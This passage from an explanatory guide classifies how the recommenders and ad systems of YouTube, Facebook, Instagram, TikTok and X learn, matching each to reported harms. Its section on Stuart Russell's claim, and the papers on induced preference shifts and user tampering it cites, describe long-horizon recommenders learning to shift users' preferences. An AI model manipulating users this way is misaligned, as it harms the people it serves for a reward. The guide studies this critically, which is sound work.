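| Delayed credit | Whether later rewards count towards earlier actions | No. The target is minutes watched of the video shown |
| Data and retraining | Source of the data, exploration, propensities and schedule | Logs of the live feed, retrained hourly. Exploration and propensities unknown |
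| Label | The narrowest label that the answers support | Supervised ranking or contextual bandit |
| Confidence | Documented, inferred or not established, with the reason | Inferred, because the paper is eight months older than the incident |
| Source | Title, date, page and the exact passage | Operator's paper, July 2024, page 4, sentence defining the training target |

*Documented* means a reliable source describes how this component learned on this surface at about this date. *Inferred* means the label depends on a further assumption, which the investigator should write down so that others can challenge it. *Not established* means the evidence doesn't support even a partial label. If the three answers come from different sources, the investigator should record the source and confidence level for each.

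"Unknown" is a valid answer, and a summary of the form shouldn't change it to "no". In the example, the paper never mentions exploration, so the investigator can't choose between supervised ranking and a contextual bandit. The partial label is still useful because the investigator now knows to ask the company whether the feed explores.

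## Recommenders named in incident reports

An investigator can fill in much of the verdict form for YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X from published papers, leaked documents and released code. The date is usually the hardest field to fill in, because most of these sources describe a feed as it was months or years before or after the reported harm.

### YouTube

In November 2017, the New York Times reported that cartoons with violent and disturbing scenes were getting past the filters of YouTube Kids, an app for small children. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018) that the main site's recommendations led viewers towards increasingly extreme videos. In June 2019, Kevin Roose's *The Making of a YouTube Radical* followed a young man whose viewing history went back to 2015. Incident 263 in the AI Incident Database is based on this article. Another New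 York Times investigation that month found that YouTube was recommending families' home videos of children to people who had been watching sexual content.

For most of this period, the closest technical source is *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). It describes a candidate generator that learns to predict which video a person will watch next. Its training examples come from all YouTube viewing, including videos embedded in other websites, so it doesn't learn only from the results of its own recommendations.

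The ranker then predicts how long a person will watch a video if YouTube shows it. Its last step is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with one change. Each watched video counts in proportion to its watch time, and each ignored one counts once. The odds that the model learns are then roughly

total watch time / number of times people ignored the video.

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 50 people watch it for an average of 6 minutes. The odds, calculated as minutes watched divided by showings without a click, are 300/950 = 0.32, close to the true average of 0.30 minutes per showing. A second video, also shown 1,000 times, has a misleading thumbnail that attracts 100 people, who leave after 1.5 minutes. Its odds are 150/900 = 0.17. A click model would rank the misleading video first, but YouTube's ranker puts it second. Covington and colleagues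 prefer watch time to clicks partly for this reason.

The training target covers only the video being recommended. If a conspiracy video leads someone to watch ten more that week, the first video gets no credit for those ten. The ranker's inputs include past viewing and how often YouTube has offered a video without success, but it is still supervised ranking by the delayed-credit test.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a later ranker, also supervised, that orders the suggestions next to a playing video. It predicts measures of engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and measures of satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and survey ratings. A formula with manually tuned weights combines the predictions. A small extra network estimates how much a video's position on the page affects clicks, so that the main model can separate this effect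 from the video's appeal.

YouTube used full reinforcement learning in one of its candidate generators, the REINFORCE learner. Roose called it a "long-term addiction machine", which goes further than the technical evidence, since the learner's published horizon is 4 to 10 hours. He also reported that one of its developers, Minmin Chen, had described it in early 2019 as YouTube's most successful launch in two years. Chen and colleagues released their paper in December 2018 without giving a launch date, and her remark suggests only that the launch came after early 2017.

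| Reported harm | Date | Closest document | What nobody outside can date or confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicalisation in Incident 263 | From September 2015 | Covington and colleagues, 2016 | When that ranker started running |
| Disturbing cartoons on YouTube Kids | November 2017 | Covington and colleagues, for the main site | Whether the children's app used the same ranker |
| Ever more extreme suggestions | March 2018 | Covington and colleagues | Whether the REINFORCE generator had launched |
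| Children's home videos | June 2019 | Chen and colleagues, 2018; Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | Which generator nominated them, and when the newer ranker took over |

Incident 263 began well before the REINFORCE learner could plausibly have launched, so the learner can't explain how it started. It might have nominated some of the videos the man saw later, but a supervised ranker would still have determined whether they appeared. Roose's statement about reinforcement learning at YouTube is therefore true, but it can't be used to classify the system behind most of the events in his story.

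There is also a dispute about how much the recommendations contributed. YouTube executives told Roose that people who watched an extreme video were, on average, recommended more moderate ones. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues studied the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021). They found little sign that recommendations were the main route to far-right videos, and concluded that what people watched on YouTube mostly reflected their wider tastes and browsing elsewhere on the web. A finding about average users doesn't rule out a strong effect on one man, but it makes it risky to infer from his story what the ranker was optimising.

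YouTube's most recent detailed account of how it ranks videos in the final stage is the 2024 paper on the Learned Ranking Function, a system YouTube launched on the watch page, the home page and Shorts. An investigator with a 2026 complaint about one of these pages should start with the label "full reinforcement learning, implemented through regression" and mark it as inferred, because the paper is two years old. That label would be wrong for the complaints from 2017 to 2019.

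### Facebook and Instagram

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive reading and viewing. The Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents about the change and published the point system in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. The system also applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

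Suppose Facebook's models make the following predictions for two posts, and ignore the multipliers.

| Response | Points | Holiday photo | Political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 2% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected points | | 0.435 | 0.525 |

The argument ranks higher although it gets fewer than half as many likes, because a comment counts as much as 30 likes whether it is friendly or angry. This calculation doesn't require reinforcement learning, since supervised models predict the responses and people set the weight of each response.

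The Journal reported that Facebook also gave extra weight to posts that its models expected to spread through long chains of reshares. This target includes activity beyond the first viewer's response, such as comments that may arrive days later. The documented method is still supervised ranking with a late label, because the target covers the later spread of the same post, much as the shop's label covers a later sale of the same kettle. It doesn't credit one ranking decision with the value of the different posts that Facebook shows next.

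The best evidence of harm also concerns the weights. According to the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. When the company cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not fall. This supports the view that the fusion layer, which contains these weights, contributed to the problem.

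Publishers and politicians also adapted to the change, which is a case of exogenous feedback. A political party in Poland told Facebook that the change had led it to shift from an even balance of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative.

Internal memos quoted by the Journal indicate that Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend one proposed fix if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook was therefore using this measure both to score posts and to choose between versions of the ranker, so its launch decisions formed a larger loop. In a complaint about the whole period from 2018 to 2020, "supervised predictions with weights set by staff, and launches judged partly by the same interactions" describes the system more accurately than any one-word label.

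#### Notifications are a different system

Facebook did use full reinforcement learning elsewhere. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform for training such systems and reports its use for push notifications. The state describes a person and a notification that Facebook might send. The action is to send or drop the notification. The reward reflects the person's later activity, with a penalty for each notification sent. A bootstrapping method estimates the return from each action. The policy replaced a supervised system for certain kinds of notification, and Gauci and colleagues report that activity and meaningful interactions improved.

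Notifications suit a longer horizon because one more message may bring someone back today but make them ignore messages next month, as Facebook's year-long notification experiment suggested. However, Gauci and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same learner at γ = 0, so a bandit might have produced some of the improvement. Facebook later renamed the platform ReAgent, and Yuxi Li's *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) also lists notification delivery among ReAgent's uses.

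On this evidence, a lawsuit that accuses Facebook of using notifications to draw teenagers back at night may concern full reinforcement learning, but a complaint about the order of posts in the News Feed does not.

#### Instagram

The inquest into the November 2017 death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, produced one of the few official findings linking recommendations to a particular death. In 2022 the coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, and that algorithms had supplied some of the self-harm material without her asking for it. He was describing what she saw on Instagram and other services, and didn't need to establish how their algorithms learned.

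Meta's published accounts of Instagram came later. *Scaling the Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), on the company's engineering blog, describes supervised predictions that a formula combines:

score = w₁ P(click) + w₂ P(like) − w₃ P(see less).

Bayesian optimisation can set the weights, but it is still myopic. The blog post is good evidence about Instagram's Explore page in 2023, but the entry for the 2017 feed should be "not established".

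*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg as telling investors, in a call about the last quarter of 2025, that Meta was working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The statement describes the architecture but doesn't specify the training objective. A language model inside a ranker could learn to predict the next click or to maximise a discounted return.

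### TikTok

In December 2021, the New York Times published a formula from an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic and said that its purpose was to explain the system to employees without technical training. The formula scores each video as

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play),

where P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value that TikTok places on the response. The app shows the videos with the highest scores. The document calls the equation highly simplified but says that the real one follows the same logic.

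The document also names the company's goals, which are retention (whether users come back) and time spent. The formula contains only responses to the video itself, so these goals don't show that training credits a video with next week's return visits. TikTok may have used retention to set the V's, or to choose which version of the system to launch, without including it in any model's training target.

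According to TikTok's document, someone who likes a certain kind of video will still tire of it and close the app. A full reinforcement learner could learn this from returns. The document instead proposes adding terms by hand, such as a negative value called "same_tag_today", or spacing similar videos apart.

Suppose each like is worth 10 points and each second of viewing 1 point. A football clip with a 10 per cent chance of a like and 20 expected seconds of viewing scores 21. A cooking clip with a 5 per cent chance and 18 seconds scores 18.5. If the app subtracts 1 point for every football clip the viewer has already seen that day, the football clip falls to 18 after three of them, and the cooking clip ranks first. The app has only subtracted 3 points, but to an outside observer it appears to be giving up a little viewing now to keep the person interested.

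Researchers and governments have mostly alleged that recommenders cause narrow, repetitive feeds and compulsive use. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran automated accounts on TikTok, one of which lingered on sad videos. After about 36 minutes of viewing, 93 per cent of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. Any of the three learning methods could have produced this result. In 2024, a group of US states sued TikTok over its effects on young people, and badly redacted passages in Kentucky's complaint revealed internal research that put the threshold for forming a habit at 260 videos. The research is strong evidence of what staff knew about users, but it doesn't show that a model received a reward when a user reached the 260th video.

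The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, partly over addictive design and "rabbit hole" effects. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that the app's design broke the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission could reach this view without deciding how the recommender learned.

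In about 2021, TikTok's feed most likely ranked videos by a weighted sum of supervised predictions. This label is inferred, because a simplified explanation for non-technical staff may leave out a learned policy that chooses the weights (the V's), like the one Tencent uses. The current system is harder to classify. Monolith is evidence about BytePlus Recommend, and *RankMixer* (2025) describes a large supervised ranker for Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese app. In January 2026 TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture that plans to retrain the recommender on US users' data, so even a good document about TikTok elsewhere may soon stop applying to American users.

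### X

X has released far more of its recommender than the other three companies have of theirs. The releases cover three periods, and they differ enough that evidence about one can't be used to draw conclusions about another.

#### The 2023 code

Twitter published much of its code in March 2023, including a description of the model that ranked posts. The model predicted the probability of several responses, and a weighted sum of those probabilities gave each post its score. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, lists the weights as 1 for a retweet, 0.5 for a like and 75 for a reply that the post's author responds to. Secondary sources differ on the weight of an ordinary reply, which the NYU page puts at 27 retweets and Bekavac and Mayer put at 27 likes, which would be 13.5 retweets.

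The release lacked the trained weights, the input data and many settings, but it showed that the system applied a fixed formula to predicted responses, so the final order came from supervised ranking.

The 2023 code also contained a rule with an obvious commercial purpose. Bekavac and Mayer found that if an author had bought a blue checkmark, the code multiplied their score by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. A 2023 complaint that paying accounts got more reach would therefore concern a rule-based component, and deleting two numbers would have fixed it. In the 2025 code these multipliers are gone or no longer run. The ranking model now receives the author's checkmark as an input, but outsiders can't tell from the release whether it raises or lowers the score.

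Two experiments match this period well. Bekavac and Mayer cite a randomised experiment which found that ranking by engagement amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. Gauthier and colleagues compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023, a few months after the first release and around the time of a July update. The label "supervised ranking" is unusually well supported for these findings.

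The match is weaker for a test-account study of the 2024 US presidential election that found a right-leaning bias in new accounts' feeds. X released no substantial update to this repository between July 2023 and September 2025. Supervised ranking is still the best guess for the election period, but it must be labeled an inference.

#### The 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer traced the September 2025 version backwards from the finished timeline, checking at each step whether the live pipeline could reach the code they were reading. The check was needed because the repository still contained three pipelines from 2023 that nothing called. Their files referred to 36 settings that no longer existed, including the 17 engagement weights of the old ranker. An investigator who searched the code for "weight" could have mistaken a system that X had stopped using for the current one.

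The live pipeline gathered about 1,700 candidate posts. A model called Navi predicted 15 kinds of engagement for each post, and the pipeline combined the predictions in a weighted sum. The released code set all 30 weights to zero and left the real values to a configuration that X did not release. The pipeline then multiplied the score by further factors. With the default settings, a reply from someone the viewer didn't follow kept 56 per cent of its score (0.75 × 0.75).

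X's code includes an optional feature that could be used for exploration by multiplying each engagement weight by a random factor that depends on the user and the day. If X switched it on, different people would see feeds with slightly different priorities, and engineers could compare the results, as Tencent's engineers do with random fusion weights. The feature is off by default and its production setting is unknown, so the code doesn't show whether X explored in this way.

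Another label recorded whether the company's language model, Grok, classified a post as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is for metrics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that used it. The pipeline could, however, log how many posts of each kind a viewer received. A system can store a politically sensitive prediction without optimising for it, so the label's presence is not evidence that the ranker had a political objective.

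#### The 2026 code

X began again with a new repository in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Larger releases followed in May and August. X (2026) explains in the notes to the May version that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads a person's engagement history and predicts 15 responses to each post. The score is again

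Σ weight × P(action).

According to the notes, X has also removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This claim is about the predictions, and the score still depends on a formula outside the transformer, with separate adjustments for repeated authors and for accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

The August release added the production weights and the training code. Antipov (2026) lists the weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. Four of the weights appear here with invented predictions for two posts.

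| Response | Weight | Friendly post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | 0.004% |
| Score | | 0.035 | 0.061 |

The provocative post ranks higher despite having half the likes and twice the reports. It would stay ahead until the predicted chance of a report reached about 0.015 per cent. A reply now counts as much as 10 likes, down from 27 in 2023, so the formula rewards argument less than it did, but it still does so because it gives every kind of reply the same value. In *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, Myers quotes the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, who argues that feeds shouldn't value "confrontational engagement" over content that people find complementary to their own views.

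The weight of −234 multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Some readers took the weight to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and Antipov notes that X's developers corrected this the next day. Secondary sources again disagree on some figures. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives 8 for a predicted follow, while Antipov gives 4.

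X also boosts some posts that few people have seen, if they are less than a day old and the author has a small following. This helps the system learn about new authors, so it partly serves as exploration. But the published settings target about the fifteenth or sixteenth place on the page, so the boost is mainly a placement rule.

Outsiders usually can't apply the delayed-credit test because they lack the training code, which X has released. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring model before publication. The available descriptions all say that the model predicts a viewer's response to the post on offer, and none includes a return, discount factor or value of a later visit. That supports the label "supervised ranking" for August 2026. The Grok systems that predict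 rule violations remain private, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, so the label doesn't extend to decisions to hide a post.

Social Media Today reported Musk's remark that the algorithm has been "purely AI" since November. This fits the verdict here, but it would fit any other learned system equally well. Regulators have not settled the question either. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches concerning the design of the checkmark, the archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, not how X ranks posts.

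### Russell's claim that feeds learn to change their users

The strongest public claim about feeds and long horizons comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he assumes that feed algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items on offer, and writes: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to push users in that direction. He repeated the claim in his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's *Social media*.

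Russell starts from an algorithm that maximises the chance of a click on the current item. Such an algorithm is not rewarded for making next month's clicks easier to predict. It can learn the strategy he describes only if its training credits today's item with those later clicks.

Suppose a moderate viewer clicks on 10 per cent of moderate videos and 6 per cent of extreme ones. After seeing 50 extreme videos, the same person would become a convert who clicks on 15 per cent of them. Conversion costs 50 × 0.04 = 2 clicks and then brings in an extra 0.05 clicks per video, so it pays for itself after 40 more. A myopic ranker never starts, because 6 is less than 10. With a discount factor applied to each video, conversion is worthwhile only if

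0.06 + 0.09γ⁵⁰ > 0.10,

which requires γ to be above about 0.984, or a horizon of roughly 60 videos.

If the moderate viewer already clicks on 12 per cent of extreme videos, the myopic ranker shows them from the beginning and the viewer is converted just the same. This is the main difficulty in testing Russell's claim on a real feed. Extreme content often attracts attention straight away, so evidence that a feed promoted it and that people changed doesn't show whether training ever rewarded the change. A sceptic can add that the reward from a slightly more predictable user is small and arrives late, and that ordinary variation in clicks might hide it from the learner.

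Most of what companies have published supports the sceptic about the period when Russell was writing. YouTube's 2016 and 2019 rankers, Facebook's point system and Twitter's released formula all scored responses to the item being ranked. This seems to have remained normal. *Impatient Bandits* describes ranking by the predicted chance of brief engagement as common in the industry, and *RecoMind* (2025) calls traditional recommenders "typically greedy one-step models".

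*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored, states the condition more carefully, attributing the incentive to manipulate users to training over long horizons. It uses simulations to show how a system trained this way can shift users' preferences so that the users are easier to satisfy, and it proposes estimating these shifts before deployment. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a simulated recommender of political content. Both papers make the mechanism credible, but because their users are simulated, neither measures how easily a real feed could learn to exploit it.

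Russell's defenders have two better arguments than citing click-through rankers. One is that selection can supply the long horizon those rankers lack, as the outer loop did in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A company that keeps launching whichever ranker has the best six-month retention might create a weaker version of that loop. The other is that large platforms have since adopted full reinforcement learning in some of their systems, including YouTube's REINFORCE generator, its Learned Ranking Function and Facebook's notifications. Their known or likely horizons range from hours to days, which may be long enough to reward drawing someone into a series of videos, but probably not to reward slowly changing their political outlook.

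A platform could distinguish between the possibilities by training the same learner twice, once with γ = 0 and once with a long horizon, giving each version to a random group of users for months, and then putting everyone on the same feed. If users of the long-horizon version had changed more, and in ways that raised its later reward, the result would strongly support Russell's claim.

Treating the feed as the only thing that adapts can also mislead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that many problems blamed on either algorithms or human behaviour come from both together, citing US politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. The Polish party on Facebook fits this pattern, since it learned from the feed's rewards over several months. That is closer to Russell's description than anything Facebook's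 ranker is known to have done.

### Verdicts

The confidence column refers to the learning method only, not to the harm.

| Platform and component | Reported harm or period | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, main ranker | Radicalisation, 2015 to 2019 | Supervised ranking | Documented for 2016 and 2019, inferred for the years around them |
| YouTube Kids | Disturbing cartoons, 2017 | None | Not established |
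| YouTube, one candidate generator | From some date between 2017 and early 2019 | Full reinforcement learning | Documented, but its part in any reported harm is not established |
| YouTube, final order | Complaints in 2026 | Full reinforcement learning through regression | Inferred from a 2024 paper |
| Facebook, News Feed | Angry and divisive posts, 2018 to 2020 | Supervised ranking with weights set by staff | Documented in leaked files |
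| Facebook, some notifications | From 2018 | Full reinforcement learning | Documented for 2018, not established for 2026 |
| Instagram | Self-harm content, 2017 | None | Not established |
| TikTok, main feed | Narrow and compulsive viewing, about 2021 | Supervised ranking with a weighted sum | Inferred from a simplified internal document |
| TikTok, main feed | Complaints in 2026 | None | Not established |
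| X, main ranker | Hostile posts and political effects, 2023 | Supervised ranking with fixed weights | Documented |
| X, boost for paid accounts | Unequal reach, 2023 | Rule-based system | Documented |
| X, main ranker | August 2026 | Supervised ranking with fixed weights | Documented, apart from the private moderation models |

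## Ad auctions and ad delivery named in incident reports

Models predict how a person would respond to both ads and friends' posts in their Facebook feed, but an ad must also win an auction against other ads, and software decides how quickly to spend the advertiser's money. News stories tend to call all of this "the ad algorithm", but an investigator has at least four parts to classify.

| Part | What it does | Usual method |
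|---|---|---|
| Prediction model | Estimates the chance that this viewer will click or buy | Supervised learning |
| Auction rule | Combines bids and predictions to pick a winner | Fixed formula |
| Budget pacer | Speeds up or slows down spending to match a schedule | Feedback control |
| Automatic bidder | Chooses bids for an advertiser who has set only a budget or a goal | Anything from a formula to full reinforcement learning |

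The last two overlap, because many pacers control spending by changing the bid.

### How a cheap ad can win

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, give Meta's auction rule as

total bid = advertiser bid + quality bid.

The advertiser bid is what one impression is worth to the advertiser in money, and the quality bid reflects the user's experience of the ad. An advertiser who pays per click gains from an impression only if the viewer clicks, so the first term should equal the bid per click times the predicted click rate. More generally,

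total value = bid × predicted action rate + quality.

Suppose a landlord advertising a flat competes with a watchmaker for two viewers.

| Ad and viewer | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Bid × rate | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, either viewer | £4 | 0.5% | 2.0p | 0.5p | 2.5p |
| Flat, first viewer | £1 | 3% | 3.0p | 0.5p | 3.5p |
| Flat, second viewer | £1 | 1% | 1.0p | 0.5p | 1.5p |

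The ad for the flat wins the first viewer's auction against a bid four times as high, solely because of its predicted click rate. It loses the second viewer's auction, although the landlord bid the same amount for both. The ad wins whenever its predicted click rate is above 2 per cent. If the model predicts a rate above 2 per cent for most people in one group and below 2 per cent for most people in another, the ad will reach the first group almost exclusively, although nobody chose to exclude the second.

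In ad auctions and delivery, only the prediction model learns. It is usually supervised, like the ads model that ByteDance tested with Monolith, even when it predicts purchases and the labels take days to arrive. The auction is a rule-based system that can turn a modest difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees an ad.

### Why a pacer is not a learner

Advertisers usually want their daily budget spread over the day. The usual solution is a *PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller*, a standard engineering device. Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest*, call such controllers the backbone of industrial pacing systems at LinkedIn, Yahoo, Alibaba and elsewhere. The controller adjusts the bid in response to the current gap between target and actual spending, the accumulated gap,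 and how fast the gap is changing. A fixed coefficient sets the strength of each response.

Suppose the target is £10 an hour and the bid starts at £1. The pacer measures each hour's error as a share of the target, then changes the bid by 0.2 times the error plus 0.05 times the accumulated error. It does not use the error's rate of change.

| Hour | Spent | Error | Accumulated error | Change in bid | New bid |
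|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +10% | £1.10 |
| 2 | £8 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +7% | £1.18 |
| 3 | £13 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −4.5% | £1.12 |

The pacer adjusts the bid every hour, and the accumulated error lets earlier hours affect the current bid. But the coefficients 0.2 and 0.05 never change, so the same errors always produce the same response. Like the thermostat with a fixed rule, the pacer has control feedback without behavioural feedback.

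A pacer can still affect who sees an ad. If it raised the landlord's bid above £2, the second viewer would also see the ad for the flat.

### Pinterest's one-step reinforcement learning

Pinterest kept its PID controller and added a learned layer that adjusts two of its coefficients. Once a day, for each campaign, the layer can raise or lower each coefficient by a fixed percentage or leave it unchanged, which gives nine possible actions. The state includes the campaign's budget, its remaining days and the previous day's results. The rewards compare the day's budget use and cost per click with those under the existing settings.

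Zhou and colleagues call this reinforcement learning and write it as a Markov decision process, but γ = 0 in the deployed system. This removes the bootstrapping term γ max Q(s′, a′) from their training formula, so the network only learns to predict each day's outcome. They describe the result as a "one-step contextual-bandit objective".

Campaigns do involve a trade-off between days. Unspent money can roll over, so cheap clicks matter more at the start, while using up the budget matters more near the end. Pinterest's engineers handle this with a formula that scores each action as

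predicted gain in budget use − β(d) × predicted rise in cost per click,

where d is the number of days left and the weight β(d) falls as the deadline approaches. Suppose an action would raise budget use by 4 per cent and cost per click by 3 per cent. With β = 2 early in the campaign, its score is 4 − 6 = −2, which is worse than changing nothing. With β = 0.5 near the end, its score is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the system may choose it. An outsider could easily mistake this for learned planning, but the engineers supplied the foresight through β.

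In a live test, the learned layer cut the effective cost per click by 0.25 per cent without reducing revenue. The system is documented as a contextual bandit, but an investigator who read only the paper's title, or only its training formula, would misclassify it.

### Why bidding is a multi-step problem

Pinterest's bandit works within a multi-step problem, because money spent on one impression is not available for the next. Suppose a bidder has £10 and every impression costs £5. Two impressions worth £6 each come up in the morning, and two worth £15 each in the evening. A bidder that maximises the value it wins in each half of the day spends its whole budget in the morning and gets £12 of value, whereas it would get £30 by waiting until the evening.

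The remaining ad budget is part of the state, and every purchase reduces it. An investigator can show this effect by subtracting each purchase's price from the budget, without running a long experiment on users.

*Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier result for second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the price set by the strongest competing bid. If a bidder knew all the prices in advance, its best bid for each impression would be the impression's value multiplied by a factor *a* that stays the same all day. In the example, the bidder wins a morning impression only if 6a is at least 5, so *a* must be at least 0.83. An evening impression needs only 0.33. With any factor between those two figures, the bidder loses the morning impression and wins the evening one. But a real bidder doesn't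 know the evening's prices in the morning, so it has to keep revising the factor.

#### A bidder tested at Alibaba

Mou, Lv and their colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, built a bidder called AIGB-Pearl and tested it on the company's shopping site Taobao.

| Element | In AIGB-Pearl |
|---|---|
| State | The time step, the share of the budget spent in the previous step, and fixed facts about the advertiser |
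| Action | The factor *a* for the next 15 minutes |
| Reward | The value of the impressions won in that time |
| Horizon | One day, or 96 steps |
| Constraint | Total spending can't exceed the budget |

A network called the planner generates a path for the day's spending. A supervised model, the evaluator, predicts how much value the whole path would bring. Training makes high-scoring paths more likely but penalises the planner for generating paths very different from recorded ones, because the evaluator may be unreliable on unfamiliar paths. When the system is running, a separate controller turns the next step of the path into a value of *a*.

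AIGB-Pearl's evaluator scores a whole day of decisions, so holding back in the morning can earn extra credit from impressions won in the evening. The reward model in Kuaishou's OneRec, by contrast, scores a single video. AIGB-Pearl therefore passes the delayed-credit test and counts as full reinforcement learning, although it trains offline and doesn't bootstrap. Another Alibaba bidder, described in *Permutation Equivariant Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2025), does bootstrap. Mou, Bai and colleagues first train a model to predict how all the competing advertisers' states will change, then use it to generate extra training data for the bidding policy.

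In a 19-day live test with 6,000 advertisers, AIGB-Pearl produced 3.0 per cent more sales by value than DiffBid, a bidder that only imitates recorded spending paths, while advertisers spent 1.1 per cent more. In a larger test of 300,000 advertisers who had set a target for their return on advertising, sales rose by 5.1 per cent but spending rose by 4.6 per cent, so sales per yuan of advertising improved by only about 0.5 per cent. A spending difference of up to 2 per cent counts as acceptable in the paper's main comparisons, and only the smaller test is within that limit. It is therefore better evidence that the system bids more skilfully rather than just spending more.

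A bidder's long horizon mainly concerns the budget rather than the people who see the ads. AIGB-Pearl's state contains no information about individual viewers, and its return only counts results up to the end of the day, so it leaves out the effects of slower changes in people, such as ads blindness.

### Equal targeting, unequal delivery

The best-known complaints about ad systems concern who sees ads for jobs and homes. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook's ad delivery could favour one group even if the advertiser did not. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which received millions of impressions. The ads in each comparison had the same target audience and differed only in budget or content. Facebook reported the sex of the people reached but not their race, so the researchers developed their own way to measure race.

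| Ads | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Identical ads, very low budget | Over 55% men |
| Identical ads, high budget | Under 45% men |
| Bodybuilding | Up to 80% men or more |
| Cosmetics | Up to 90% women or more |
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Taxi company jobs | 75% Black |

The job figures are the most extreme cases and come from ads that Facebook optimised for clicks. Housing ads with identical targeting and budgets also reached different audiences, from about 51 per cent to over 72 per cent Black. Ali and colleagues caution that these results describe their own ads, not housing or job ads in general.

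The budget result doesn't require any learning. If other advertisers bid more for women, an ad with a small budget loses more of the auctions for women and reaches mostly men. This would happen even if the prediction model gave everyone the same score.

To test the effect of ad content, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image data. Facebook delivered the ads to significantly different audiences. Viewers couldn't see the pictures, so the difference must have come from Facebook's automated processing of the images. The experiment is much more informative than an audit with test accounts because it separates the platform's prediction from the viewers' response. It doesn't show how Facebook trained the model, however, since a supervised ranker and a contextual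 bandit can both take an image as input.

### The housing case and its settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of enabling housing discrimination, partly through its ad delivery. According to Ali and colleagues, Facebook replied at the time that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery systems played a part. The case later passed to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June 2022 and obtained a settlement six days later, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023) recounts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* gives the civil penalty as $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. Meta also had to stop offering housing advertisers targeting options that directly described or related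 to characteristics protected by the Act.

Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement* quotes the Justice Department's allegation that, in delivering ads, Meta used information related to sex and race "to predict which advertisement is most relevant to which user". The lawsuit ended without a trial, so this remains one side's account. It fits the transparent-image experiment, and it includes no claim about planning over time.

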